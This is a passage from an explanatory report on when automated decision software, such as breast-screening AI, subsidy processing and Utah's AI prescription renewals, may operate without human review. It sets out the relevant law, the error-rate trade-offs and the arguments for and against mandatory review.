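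The Next Web criticised the evidence for the certificate. Vara presents the German study as an important basis for it, but that study tested software as an aid to radiologists, who still read every examination. Vara's announcement, which came before the criticism, also cites seven years of monitoring the software on every case in clinical use. This monitoring is useful evidence of how the software behaves at different sites. But no breast AI was certified to work alone during those years, so the monitoring can't show what happens to women, or to radiologists' other work, once nobody reads the examinations the software clears. Eisemann and colleagues did estimate the effect on cancer detection, but a programme that plans to let the software work alone should still run it silently first and follow the women for several years.

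### When the law requires a person

A planner may complete all nine steps and still not be allowed to automate. A rule that a person must look at every case is a constraint that keeps the automated set empty, whatever the error rates are. It has the same effect as an unlimited fixed charge δ on every automated case. An unlimited λ would also rule out automation, except where the algorithm makes no errors.

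The planner can still calculate what is lost by following the rule. In the subsidy office, people would make about 272 errors a year on the 34,000 applications. Software with an error rate of 0.03% would make about ten, which count as 51 at λ = 5. Having people review every application therefore adds the equivalent of about 221 human errors a year and takes up caseworkers' time. If the board decided by weighing errors instead, it would choose human review only with a λ above about 27.

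Many laws that appear to require a person to decide every case allow exceptions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for a human to intervene. If the decision uses health data, the planner also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

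The subsidy office would probably need a law that authorises its software. It couldn't avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker approve every answer without reading it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, including AI in many medical devices. For those devices, the duty applies from 2 August 2028. Oversight can mean that somebody monitors the system and can stop it, without reading each case. Vara says ATMON provides the oversight that the Act will require. Regulators' view may depend on how much of the monitoring people do, since a program that watches another program isn't human oversight by itself.

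National screening guidelines can be a stricter barrier than certification. A CE mark lets Vara sell the software, but each country decides whether its programme may use it, and Vara acknowledges that some customers' guidelines don't yet permit unread examinations. Vara also made its earlier certification, for software that replaces one of two readers, subject to national guidelines.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general ban on unsupervised medical AI. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them. It has been less clear about prescribing. In January 2026 the agency declined to comment on Utah's AI prescription renewals and called them outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. By July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*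 (2026) reported that state and federal law technically didn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah had waived its own rules and the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

Companies and patients can't count on this permission lasting. The FDA could change its mind, and Utah can end either pilot at any time for any reason. A hospital that relied on such a pilot would need to keep enough doctors to take the work back.

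### Should the law require human review of every case?

The best argument for such a rule is that planners can wrongly conclude that an error rate is zero, and an organisation that wants to save money has a motive to believe them. A regulator can easily check whether a doctor signed each decision, but it may lack the expertise to check a triage score, a test set and an audit.

A person may also notice something that the algorithm was not designed to assess. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who asks for a prescription renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. A doctor can judge whether the drug caused it. The planner's test will not measure this benefit if it counts only whether renewal was appropriate on the recorded facts.

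The argument against the rule is that reviewers' time could do more good elsewhere. If caseworkers check all 34,000 of the software's answers and catch five of its ten errors, they prevent one error per 6,800 checks. If the same effort spent on harder applications would prevent one error per 100 readings, it could prevent 340 errors instead of five. Reviewers may also stop looking for mistakes this rare.

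Waiting for a doctor can also do harm. Doctronic said in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and its founders wrote that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. They have a commercial interest in saying so, and the pilot hasn't yet shown that automatic renewals improve anyone's health. But a rule requiring review doesn't account for the harm to a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets.

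These arguments support a rule that starts with human review and allows exceptions when evidence supports them. When the licensing board asked for Doctronic's suspension, the state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Their review protects patients while the state collects data. Once the software works alone, the protection has to come from the audits and from doctors still available to take the cases back. A legislature could write both into the exception by requiring a minimum number of audited cases and a minimum number of staff.
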